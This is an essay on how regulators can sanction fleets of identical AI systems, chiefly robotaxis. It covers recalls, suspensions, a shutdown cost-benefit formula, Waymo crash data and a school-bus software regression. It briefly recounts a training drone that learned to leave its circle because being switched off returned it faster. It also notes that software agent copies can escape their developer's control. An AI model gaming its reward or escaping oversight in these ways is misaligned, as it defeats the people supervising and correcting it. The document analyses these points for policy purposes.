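# Sanctions for AI systems that run as many identical copies

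## Why suspending one copy suspends them all

A fleet is all the copies of one AI system that a single developer or operator keeps in service. Examples include one company's robotaxis, the medical devices that run one program, and the simultaneous instances of a chatbot. When a fleet causes harm, regulators' remedies range from ordering a software repair to banning the product. The choice is awkward because much of the law on dangerous conduct, especially driving law, assumes that an authority can remove one bad actor and leave everyone else alone.

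An ordinary driving ban works that way. In Great Britain a court can disqualify someone who commits a driving offence or collects 12 or more penalty points within three years. According to the government's guide *Driving disqualifications*, a ban for points lasts six months, or 12 months if it is the driver's second disqualification within three years and two years if it is the third. The Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for the criminal courts of England and Wales, asks judges to consider punishment, crime reduction, rehabilitation and public protection when setting a ban's length. It also warns them against bans longer than necessary, partly because a long ban may tempt people to drive unlawfully.

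California's Department of Motor Vehicles can put a negligent driver on probation or restrict, suspend or revoke their licence, without affecting any other driver. Its hearing officers weigh the driver's record and attitude, how likely the conduct is to recur, the probable deterrent effect, and how many miles the person drives. Someone who crashes because they lack skill in driving at night or on the freeway may keep a restricted licence.

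The cars in a robotaxi fleet all run the same automated driving system, the software and sensors that drive a car without a human driver. If that software fails to recognise a lowered railway barrier in one car, it will fail in any other car that meets the same scene. Suppose a fault causes one crash in every 10 million miles, and each of 2,000 cars drives 50,000 miles a year. The fleet then drives 100 million miles and has an expected ten such crashes a year. The first car to crash is no worse than the others and just happened to meet the triggering conditions first, so taking it off the road only lowers the expected number to 9.995.

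In *Remedies for Robots*, Lemley and Casey (2019) discuss what they call the robot death penalty, a court order to shut a robot down. They write that stopping only the machine that did the harm, while others keep running its code, would make no logical sense and would amount to punching the robot to relieve one's feelings. By shutting a robot down, they therefore mean destroying its code in every copy, though the company could still sell robots that run on different code. They also consider a "hive mind", a fleet whose members pool what each has learned. If a hive mind goes wrong, every member has to stop unless engineers can identify and isolate the faulty input.

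The two lawyers think courts should use this power rarely. A court should have strong evidence that the system does more harm than good, and should first look for a less intrusive remedy. They are more willing to shut down a robot that falls below the standard of care if competing systems can replace it. They are more reluctant when a system has taught itself something valuable, because its good and bad behaviour may have the same source and a shutdown ends both.

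Most of this caution concerns permanent destruction, which is much harsher than what regulators usually do. A suspended fleet keeps its code and can return to service. But the question about replacements applies to a suspension of any length, because passengers and patients turn to something else on the first day.

Two years earlier, Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, had approached the matter through accident liability in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). He argued that a single driver, the operating system, in effect guides the whole fleet, so courts should judge a crash by the fleet's aggregate performance, whatever the circumstances. In his view, a manufacturer meets its duty to design a reasonably safe system if testing before sale shows that the fleet drives at least twice as safely as conventional vehicles. The manufacturer must also warn buyers of the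 remaining risk, which it could do by disclosing what the car costs to insure.

Treating the fleet as one driver explains why an order has to reach every car, but it also makes a simple count of incidents misleading. If each of the 2,000 cars committed one three-point offence every ten years, the fleet would commit 200 offences a year and, as a single driver, reach 12 points in about a week. A person with the same record as one of the cars would never come near a ban. An authority that judges fleets as drivers therefore has to use rates per mile, much as California already takes a person's mileage into account.

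However, a fleet can be twice as safe as human drivers on average and still make the same correctable mistake repeatedly. In Geistfeld's account, the manufacturer remains liable for programming errors and hardware failures however good the average is. A regulator needs evidence of both the fleet's average safety and its pattern of repeated faults.

### Where the copies differ or lie out of reach

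A fault in one copy means the whole fleet is faulty only if the fault is in the shared code. Lemley and Casey make an exception for manufacturing defects that affect only one robot or one batch. A car with a cracked sensor, for example, can be repaired while the rest of the fleet stays in service.

Copies can also differ in version, because a developer may send an update to some before others. An update can introduce a new fault, known as a regression, that copies on the older version do not have. Two instances of one general-purpose AI model can also behave quite differently. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe in *How to Count AIs* that what an AI agent ends up pursuing depends on its training, the provider's standing instructions, the user's requests and the memories it has accumulated. If one business customer's instructions cause the trouble, withdrawing the model from every other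 customer does not fix it.

Some faults are present in every copy but appear only in certain conditions. Software that handles city streets well may do badly at freeway speed, and a car that never goes on the freeway will never show the fault. Regulators can therefore restrict where the copies operate. California's 2026 rules keep driverless heavy trucks off most local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, except on direct routes between places such as depots and fuelling stations. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* gives the complexity of residential neighbourhoods, school zones and city centres as the reason.

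A permit to operate also applies only in the state that issued it. *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, guidance from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, assigns the safety design and performance of vehicles to the federal agency, and human drivers and the operation of vehicles to the states. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tabulates the resulting patchwork of state laws on testing and deployment in *Highly automated vehicles* (2026). When one state suspends a permit, as California did with the robotaxi company Cruise, all the copies in that state stop, but identical copies with the same fault may lawfully keep driving in other states.

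The last difficulty is that the party being sanctioned may not possess the copies. A robotaxi company has its own cars and can call them in. Where customers own the machines, Lemley and Casey see a due process problem, because a court generally cannot take property from people who were not party to the case. They would let a court order the defendant to send out changed software, and are more comfortable with this if owners can decline it, but they think an "upgrade" whose real purpose is to disable the product goes too far. Copies of pure software can escape control altogether. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for registering AI agents, would group an agent and its copies into one "collection" under one responsible legal person. It concedes that a copy made outside that structure escapes direct control. The remaining remedies are for banks, airlines and other businesses to refuse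 to deal with the copy and for the authorities to revoke the agent that made it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.

### Who bears the sanction

Software has no licence or money to lose. Lemley and Casey say that an order against a robot is really an order for someone else to write code that changes what the robot does. They expect the order to usually fall on the owner, but note that most owners lack the skill to change the program and may not have the right to. The developer can change it, although removing something a system has learned is harder than deleting a line that a programmer wrote.

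Their article opens with a drone that engineers were training to fly towards the centre of a circle. Each time it left the circle, they switched it off and carried it back in. The drone learned to leave when it was far from the centre because that was the quickest way back, so being switched off worked as a reward. A penalty changes a learning system's behaviour only if someone builds it into the system's calculations, and the developer employs the people who can do this.

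In a consultation on self-driving cars, the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales proposed that an identifiable entity should vouch for each automated driving system and face regulatory sanctions if a faulty system caused an accident. Most respondents agreed. The final recommendation, as reported by Highways News in *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, puts the sanctions on the company or body that obtained the authorisation. Others have suggested issuing a driver's licence to the vehicle itself. *How might Driver Licensing and Vehicle Registration evolve* (2022) notes that this would blur the line between manufacturer and driver, and could make the manufacturer answerable for crashes as well as for design.

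Arbel and colleagues disagree that sanctions on people are enough. They argue that developers and users may take all reasonable care and still be unable to predict or supervise each decision of a capable agent, so the law should give the agents reasons of their own to behave. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run, which would hold the money and computing power those AIs need for their goals. Damages would reduce those resources, so the AIs in charge would take precautions to protect them. This argument may suit autonomous agents that trade and make contracts, but it hardly applies to a driving system or an insulin pump, which holds no assets. Even an A-corp's losses would fall on its human owners. For the fleets now in service, the developer or the operator pays, makes repairs or stops operating.

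### What a sanction is for

Banning a human driver serves several purposes at once, and a judge seldom has to consider them separately. With a fleet of identical AI drivers, a remedy that serves one purpose may do nothing for another.

Incapacitation prevents harm by stopping the activity. A suspension does this immediately for every car in the territory, but it doesn't repair anything. Deterrence works by making carelessness hurt the developer's budget and reputation more than taking care would. Whether this produces safer systems is a separate question of theory and evidence.

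Identical copies make faults easier to repair. Corrected code can improve thousands of cars overnight, whereas retraining a bad driver improves only that driver. But a fix that costs almost nothing may give the developer little reason to be more careful next time.

The fourth aim is to find out what happened, and it is the easiest to neglect once the cars are moving again. Lemley and Casey point out that taking a robot out of service allows tests that nobody could run while it was working. Investigators can do this without stopping the whole fleet, by keeping one copy of the faulty version and running it through the same scene a thousand times, which is impossible with a human driver. They also need the developer's records, and California's 2026 rules let the DMV request specific information about incidents on public roads.

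### The remedies, from narrowest to widest

The mildest remedies leave the service running. Under a repair deadline, the developer must correct a fault by a set date or within a set amount of use, and the fleet may keep operating with the fault until then.

A recall places the manufacturer under a formal, public duty to repair or remove a defective product. For software, the repair is usually an update sent to every copy over a network, and the product often stays in use during the recall.

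A rollback returns every copy to an earlier version of the software. It suits faults that an update introduced, because the earlier version doesn't have them, but it also removes any improvements the update made.

An interim remedy is a temporary measure, often a limit on use, that applies until the permanent repair is ready. It lowers the risk but does not fix its cause.

An operating restriction limits where, when, how fast or in what numbers a fleet may operate. The rest of the service continues, so the restriction works best when the regulator knows which conditions trigger the fault.

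Recalls and operating restrictions can overlap. *Regulating Driving Automation Safety* (Wansley, 2024) describes how NHTSA has used its recall power to direct rapid changes to defective driving software. It argues that the agency should also use recalls to make developers of unreasonably risky systems restrict where those systems operate until the developers have safer code.

A suspension temporarily withdraws permission to operate. It stops the whole fleet within the authority's territory, including cars that would never have encountered the conditions that trigger the fault.

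Revocation takes the permission away permanently. The developer may be able to apply again, but only as a new applicant with no right to resume.

A withdrawal takes a product or model off the market so that no one can use it. Of all the remedies, it has the widest reach in principle, but it depends the most on whether the developer still controls the copies.

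## How to tell whether a shutdown prevents more harm than it causes

Substitute harm is the harm people suffer while using whatever replaces a suspended fleet, and it is easy to overlook. If a robotaxi with a known fault hits a cyclist, investigators will trace the crash to the fault, but nobody connects a passenger's injury in an ordinary taxi with the suspension that led the passenger to take it. A regulator can therefore account for substitute harm only by estimating it.

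### Counting both sides

Let E be the fleet's weekly use, measured, for example, in miles for cars, days of treatment for a medical device, or conversations for a chatbot. When a product is shut down, patients may go without treatment, and users may go elsewhere for their conversations, as Italians did when ChatGPT went offline there in 2023. Let hA be the harm the system does per unit of use, including harm from the fault. While the fleet runs, it does E·hA of harm a week.

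After a shutdown some of that use simply stops, because people stay at home or put the trip off. Let s be the share that moves to a substitute and hS the substitute's harm per unit of use. The harm is then s·E·hS a week. Subtracting one from the other, multiplying by the number of weeks w, and adding T, the harm done by the act of stopping, gives

change in harm = wE(s·hS − hA) + T

If the result is positive, the shutdown does more harm than it prevents. Leaving T aside, the sign depends only on whether s·hS is larger than hA. A bigger fleet or a longer shutdown makes the gain or loss larger but doesn't change the sign.

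Suppose a self-driving fleet covers 10 million miles a week and has 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, or 8 a week. Human drivers have 4 per million and would take over 80% of the fleet's miles if it were shut down. A full shutdown would therefore replace the 8 crashes with 32, adding 24 a week. It would reduce harm only if human drivers took over less than 20% of the miles, or if the fleet's crash rate were above 3.2 per million.

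Now suppose that the fault affects only 5% of the miles, say those with roadworks, and that the crash rate there is 10 per million miles. Those 500,000 miles account for 5 of the 8 weekly crashes. If the regulator stops only those miles and 80% of them move to human drivers, the 5 crashes fall to 1.6, a reduction of 3.4 a week. The other 9.5 million miles have just 3 crashes a week, and stopping them as well would add 27.4. A full shutdown would therefore cause a net increase of 24 crashes a week.

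The passengers might also stay in the same cars and take other roads. Away from the fault, the fleet has about 0.3 crashes per million miles. If the detour makes each trip a fifth longer, the 500,000 miles a week become 600,000 and produce about 0.2 crashes, so the restriction prevents 4.8 crashes a week instead of 3.4. This assumes the other roads are no harder for the cars than their usual ones. If the cars crashed 2.7 times per million miles on the detour, the passengers would be no safer than with human drivers.

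The formula assumes that without the shutdown the fault would have lasted all w weeks. Once the developer has repaired it, the whole fleet in this example has about 0.3 crashes per million miles, and every further week off the road adds about 29 crashes. If a regulator takes a month to check a repair that took two days, the delay causes extra crashes, although the check may be worth it if the repair might not work.

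The term s is the hardest to estimate, because riders don't all switch to a car. A reader of The Argument, an online magazine, suggested in a comment that a robotaxi service resembles public transport more than a private car, so safety comparisons should include riders who come from other kinds of transport. The formula can account for this if hS is an average over the substitutes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of the miles went to human drivers and 40% to buses with 0.5 injury crashes per million passenger miles. The full shutdown would then add 10 crashes a week instead of 24. Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, and a rider who switches to their own car doesn't replace those miles.

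### What Waymo's record supplies

The best real figures come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which publishes a running comparison of its cars with human drivers. By June 2026, the comparison covered 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21.

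Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, regardless of who was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas. Analysts weight it towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes. They also raise the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would still be about 2.6, nearly four times Waymo's.

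The break-even share is Waymo's rate divided by the human rate. A full shutdown adds injury crashes if s is above this share, which varies considerably between cities.

| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 18% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 10% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 13% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 16% |
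| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 29% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 35% |

In an earlier update, Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week and estimated that this prevented one serious-injury crash about every eight days. That estimate assumes that s is 1, meaning that humans would otherwise have driven every mile. If s is 0.8, the estimate falls to about one every ten days. Under the same assumptions, a full shutdown would add about nine crashes a week that cause injuries of any severity.

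Waymo's staff have also published a peer-reviewed study using the method. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and 11 crash types. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, has since provided independent support. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars in four cities had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people usually report to the police. This measure includes many minor collisions, so it isn't directly comparable with Waymo's injury figures. Taken at face value, the 68% figure puts the break-even share at 32%.

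hS should describe the cars that stranded riders would take instead, and none of these benchmarks quite does. Many riders would call a ride-hail driver, but Waymo says that no public data give crash rates for taxi and ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes. Data on newer cars can partly fill this gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, covering insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features. Comparing Waymo with newer cars therefore changes the result little, though comparing it with ride-hail drivers might change it more.

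In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used federal reports from several robotaxi operators and found that about half of the driverless crashes involved an empty car. In this sample, someone was injured in 14% of crashes involving an empty robotaxi, 44% of those involving an occupied one, and 66% of those where a human was driving. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human-driven crashes. Waymo replies that its reduction in airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is inside, is about as large as its reduction in injuries.

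Jang's correction matters for judging how well the software drives, but less for deciding on a shutdown. A human-driven taxi always has at least one person in it who could be injured, and that injury would be a harm however well the software drives.

Jang also warns that the operators write the crash narratives. A language model that classified the crashes from these narratives identified only 7 of the 26 in which the robotaxi had hit the other party, according to the recorded point of contact. Researchers who rely on the narratives may therefore blame the robotaxis too rarely. IIHS's president, David Harkey, thinks current federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

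Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, concluded in January that we don't know. The IIHS study has since answered part of the question for one company, but we still don't know how its vehicles compare with human drivers on deaths. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, which makes a little over one death per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even if a fleet had no deaths over that distance, a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have the same result by chance about 4% of the time.

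Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, made the same point in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, when Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. He estimated that at that pace the company might need 20 years without a death to show it was no worse than the average American driver. The fleet has since grown so much that his timetable no longer applies, but Waymo still says it has too few miles to report deaths separately from serious injuries. It also cites its simulations of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, and they cover only crashes that humans have had.

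The comparison also leaves out freeways, so it can't settle whether California was right to ban Waymo from them in November 2026 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). And it pools every software version since the service began, so if last week's update introduced a regression, the average over 271 million miles would hardly change. The record is good evidence about hS and the fleet's usual hA, but for a new fault the regulator needs data on the current version in the conditions that trigger it.

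### The harm done by stopping

T can be large. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco cut power to about 30% of the city. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at darkened junctions or in traffic lanes. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

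Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars were already programmed to treat a junction with dead signals as a four-way stop, but sometimes to request confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go. This precaution had worked in smaller power cuts. That day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and so many requested confirmation at once that a queue built up and some cars blocked the road while they waited. Waymo eventually suspended the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It then sent the whole fleet an update that gives the cars more information about power cuts.

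A comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the street could mean moving particular cars first. That is hard if the company's remote staff handle each car separately. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised but declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote workers it had per car. Both figures would help a regulator estimate T.

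In the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026, passengers bore a larger share of the harm. At least 100 cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the road, and the police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stall to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which made each car follow its "minimum risk" procedure and stop where it was. Several drivers rear-ended stopped cars. Some passengers were stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, where the emergency button brought no effective help, until traffic police got them out. The police reported no injuries.

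Stopping in lane may be a sensible last resort for one car that can't determine how to proceed, since other traffic can go round it, but it becomes dangerous when a hundred cars do it at once on ring roads and flyovers. China has since drafted a mandatory standard that would require a car that loses its connection to handle the situation with its onboard system.

Both events are closer to a worst case than to what a regulator would normally cause, and neither was a sanction. Waymo's pause during a storm on 18 November 2026 is a better guide to a planned halt. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, the company had tracked the storm and reduced the number of cars on the road before stopping service. One car still blocked a flooded junction and the water disabled another, but nothing on the scale of the power cut followed. Waymo had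 prepared less for the Fourth of July fireworks, after which dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some ran out of charge and blocked the streets.

So T depends heavily on how the authority words its order. An order to "stop all vehicles now" could cause a mass stall. An order to accept no new passengers, finish current trips and return to depots in stages might keep T near zero, though vehicles would drive with the fault for a few more hours. In the invented example, even the worst miles produce 5 injury crashes a week, or about one every 34 hours, so those extra hours would add little harm unless the danger is immediate.

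T matters most when the stop is short. If the act of stopping the faulty 5% of miles caused 7 crashes, the restriction would take just over two weeks to make up for them at 3.4 a week. A regulator who stops and restarts a fleet after each incident incurs T every time.

### Disasters, trust and bystanders

Average crash rates come from ordinary weeks. A fleet of identical copies could have an excellent record for years and then receive one bad update that makes every car dangerous on the same morning. Human drivers don't fail together like that, so comparing their average crash rate with the fleet's may make the fleet look safer than it is.

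The formula can include such a disaster if the regulator can put bounds on it. If the disaster has probability p each week and would cause D crashes, a shutdown prevents a further p·D crashes a week on average. At 50,000 miles a year per car, the fleet in the example has about 10,000 cars. If each car injured someone, D would be 10,000, and the full shutdown would break even at a weekly probability of 0.24%, or about one such disaster in eight years. Past driving can't rule out that probability, because 300 weeks without a disaster would show with 95% confidence only that the weekly probability is below about 1%.

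The objection is a sound criticism of averages, but a conceivable disaster isn't enough reason to stop a fleet, because the developer can make D smaller. If each update goes to 2% of the cars first, a bad one reaches 200 cars before anyone notices, and the break-even probability rises to 12% a week. The regulator can ask for proof that updates go out in stages and that the cars stay safe without a network. An immediate full stop may still be right if there is specific evidence of danger, such as intruders in the system that sends the updates, however good the crash record.

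Crash statistics also leave out some harm that has already happened. They include a driver's collision with a stalled robotaxi, but not the harm to a patient who gets worse in an ambulance that can't get past one.

Another, longer-term objection is that a suspension might damage public trust and delay a technology that would save many lives. People who make this argument often cite *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves at RAND, an American research organisation. They modelled 500 possible futures for American road deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, are about 90% safer by 2035, and have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect,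 and the cars have saved 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in every future the researchers modelled, partly because cars that drive more miles improve faster.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. Nobody could buy such a car in 2020, and the results depend on assumptions about how quickly the software improves and how quickly people adopt it. RAND also disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, and said this did not influence the report. Most importantly, the study compares introduction dates 20 years apart, and a suspension of a few weeks is a much shorter delay unless it leads to a longer one.

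A shutdown could delay the spread of self-driving cars, but so could leaving the fleet running. Kalra herself warned that a backlash after a single crash, even by a relatively safe car, could bring the industry to a halt. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that after the stall in Wuhan, China suspended new robotaxi licences and stopped companies from adding cars to their fleets, including companies whose cars had not stalled. Apollo Go's service in the city stayed off for four months. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that it came back only in outlying districts, and that the company had still not published the cause or the repairs.

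In the example, each year of delay in doubling the fleet would result in about 1,250 more injury crashes, if the added cars performed like the existing ones. Lowering the chance of a one-year delay by one percentage point would therefore prevent about 12 crashes on average. This favours whatever keeps the public's confidence, which may well be a prompt, limited restriction with a published explanation. The trust argument supports leniency only if the sanction would reduce people's confidence more than the next crash would.

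The last objection is that it is wrong to expose people to a fault that the developer and the regulator know about, even if total injuries fall. A pedestrian never agreed to the risk and may never ride in a robotaxi. Someone with a broken leg is not comforted by knowing that human drivers would have injured several other people.

Part of the reply is that pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either, and they benefit from the safer fleet along with the passengers. In Waymo's figures through June 2026, its cars had 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, compared with 93 predicted by the human-driver benchmark, and 9 involving cyclists, compared with 65. A shutdown would expose both groups to the higher crash rate of human drivers.

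But averages for all pedestrians can hide a group that does worse. If a fault made the cars slow to recognise wheelchairs, wheelchair users could face more danger even as total pedestrian injuries fell. A regulator can meet this part of the objection by running the calculation separately for each group at risk and refusing to offset one group's losses with another's gains. Waymo says that judging whether its cars are safe enough requires a separate safety case, which has to show that no unreasonable risk remains, and it doesn't treat its crash record as proof.

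Knowledge of the fault also creates a duty that the totals don't remove. If the developer can repair the fault or keep the cars away from the places where it appears, it has no excuse for leaving people exposed, and the objection and the formula lead to the same decision. They conflict only when nobody can isolate the fault. In the example, a full shutdown would then prevent eight crashes a week, five of them from the known fault, but human drivers would cause 32. An authority may still choose the shutdown, but it owes the people in those 32 crashes an explanation of why they count for less.

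## Recalling software that is repaired over the air

Carmakers in the United States must by law report any safety defect they discover and repair it free of charge. Congress created the recall system in the 1960s, when a repair meant a visit to a workshop. Developers of driving software can now repair every copy within days, and sometimes finish before they report the defect, so the purpose of a recall in those cases is open to question.

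### How a US recall works

The manufacturer usually decides whether a defect exists, but NHTSA can push it to decide by investigating. The agency's Office of Defects Investigation starts with a preliminary evaluation and may move on to an engineering analysis, in which it studies crashes and tests vehicles in more depth. An investigation can end without a recall. *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (Reuters, 2026) reports that NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation after four years because it had seen little demonstrated hazard to drivers.

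Once a manufacturer determines that a defect exists, it has five working days to send NHTSA a Part 573 report, named after the federal regulation that requires it. In the report, the manufacturer describes the defect and the danger, estimates how many vehicles are affected, gives a chronology and explains the repair. The five days run from that determination, however long ago the first incident happened. NHTSA holds that a manufacturer can't put off the deadline by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion, but it is hard to prove when a manufacturer should have known about the defect.

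The manufacturer must then repair or replace the product or refund its price, and must write to the owners, normally within 60 days. NHTSA acknowledges the report by letter. *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) is one such letter, about a Waymo recall. The agency asked Waymo to check the public summary of the defect, to amend its report to describe the permanent repair, and to send eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones. It did not approve the repair, because the law does not require its approval.

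If a manufacturer refuses to act, NHTSA can order a recall. It makes an initial decision that a defect exists, hears the company's objections, and then issues a final order, which the company can fight in court. The agency seldom goes that far, because manufacturers who face a possible order tend to start a "voluntary" recall. If the agency doubts that a repair works, it can open a recall query, an investigation of the remedy that may lead it to demand a new or wider recall. It can also seek fines, for example for late reports. In 2015 Congress set the maximum fine for a related series of violations at $105 million, which has since risen with inflation.

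A recall does not automatically take a vehicle off the road. A manufacturer can advise owners to park outside or stop driving, but the advice is not binding. Dealers cannot legally sell a new car with an unrepaired defect, but this rule has little effect on a robotaxi company that keeps its cars. When Cruise recalled its software in November 2023, its driverless cars were already off California's roads because the state had suspended its permit.

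The word "recall" can easily mislead. Waymo carried out one recall by sending new software to the affected robotaxis, which stayed in service. Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) wrongly reported that this recall had "removed 3,067 robotaxis from the road".

### An update that introduced a fault

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. Waymo's cars were programmed to do this. They also had features to keep them from delaying priority vehicles, including buses.

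Waymo reported the defect to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which explains how these instructions came into conflict. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. The system then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The priority-vehicle features were older than the release, but Waymo says they had not caused this behaviour before.

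The fault was therefore a regression. The engineers had changed the prediction method, but the failure appeared in a rule about buses that they had not changed, which shows why regressions are hard to anticipate.

Most of the fleet had the new software by mid-September. The first known event, as Waymo later identified it, was on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then carried on before the stop arm had folded away. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to students getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October after a media report about the Atlanta incident. Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought other incidents were very likely to have occurred.

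Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to issue a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo tested the hotfix and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Its Safety Board decided on a recall only on 2 December, after reviewing the evidence, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

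Waymo's recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The company owned and had already updated all of them, so it had no other owners to notify and no repairs to schedule. It reported 12 traffic citations, dated between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. The recall listing *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* gives 8 December as the day NHTSA received the report, which is within the five-working-day deadline, although the published copy is dated 10 December.

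Releasing the August software in stages did not expose the fault in time, and a small first stage probably could not have. Waymo's cars drove two million miles a week and received twelve citations in about nine weeks, or about one per 1.5 million miles. If Waymo had tried the software on 2% of its cars, they would have driven about 40,000 miles a week and received a citation roughly every 37 weeks. Even if the cars passed buses five times as often as the police or schools noticed, the first such pass would have come after more than seven weeks on average. Staged updates catch faults that show up right away, but developers have to look for rare regressions, for example by running recorded encounters with school buses through each new release.

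Staging also delayed the repair. Between the decision on 30 October and the last installation on 17 November, the fleet drove about five million miles, though a shrinking share of those miles were driven with the fault. Rolling back to the software from before August would also have removed the fault, but Waymo would have lost the new prediction method. Waymo did not explain in its report why it preferred a hotfix.

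### What happened after the repair

The Austin Independent School District in Texas counted 19 incidents of Waymo cars passing its stopped school buses, according to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, which quotes the district's letter to the company. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that it had updated the software. In one of those five, a car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the bus, while the student was still in the road.

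The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could be sure the cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses. According to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*, NHTSA had emailed Waymo on 24 November to ask whether it had paused service at those times or planned to. The agency did not order a pause.

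Some of the cars may not have received the hotfix by the time of the five incidents, so those incidents do not prove that it failed. Later incidents are harder to explain that way. The district reported another on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo had finished installing the hotfix, and had counted 20 in total by early January.

One of the January incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot order a recall, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No",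 and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

The recalled software had made cars drive on because of a wrong prediction. In this case the car stopped correctly and requested help, but a person gave it the wrong answer. Even a complete fix to the prediction could not have prevented that, although Waymo could change when its cars request help and how it trains the people who respond. A Part 573 report identifies a defect and its remedy, but the public cares whether cars pass stopped school buses, whatever the reason.

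Five human drivers also passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. A pause at school times would have moved some of Waymo's passengers into cars with human drivers, so it would have reduced violations only if Waymo's cars passed buses more often than human drivers did. Waymo's Safety Board had figures for human drivers when it decided on the recall, but the company left them out of its report. The NTSB's account, released in March 2026, is preliminary. The agency has yet to determine a probable cause and is also looking at the other Austin incidents, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route.

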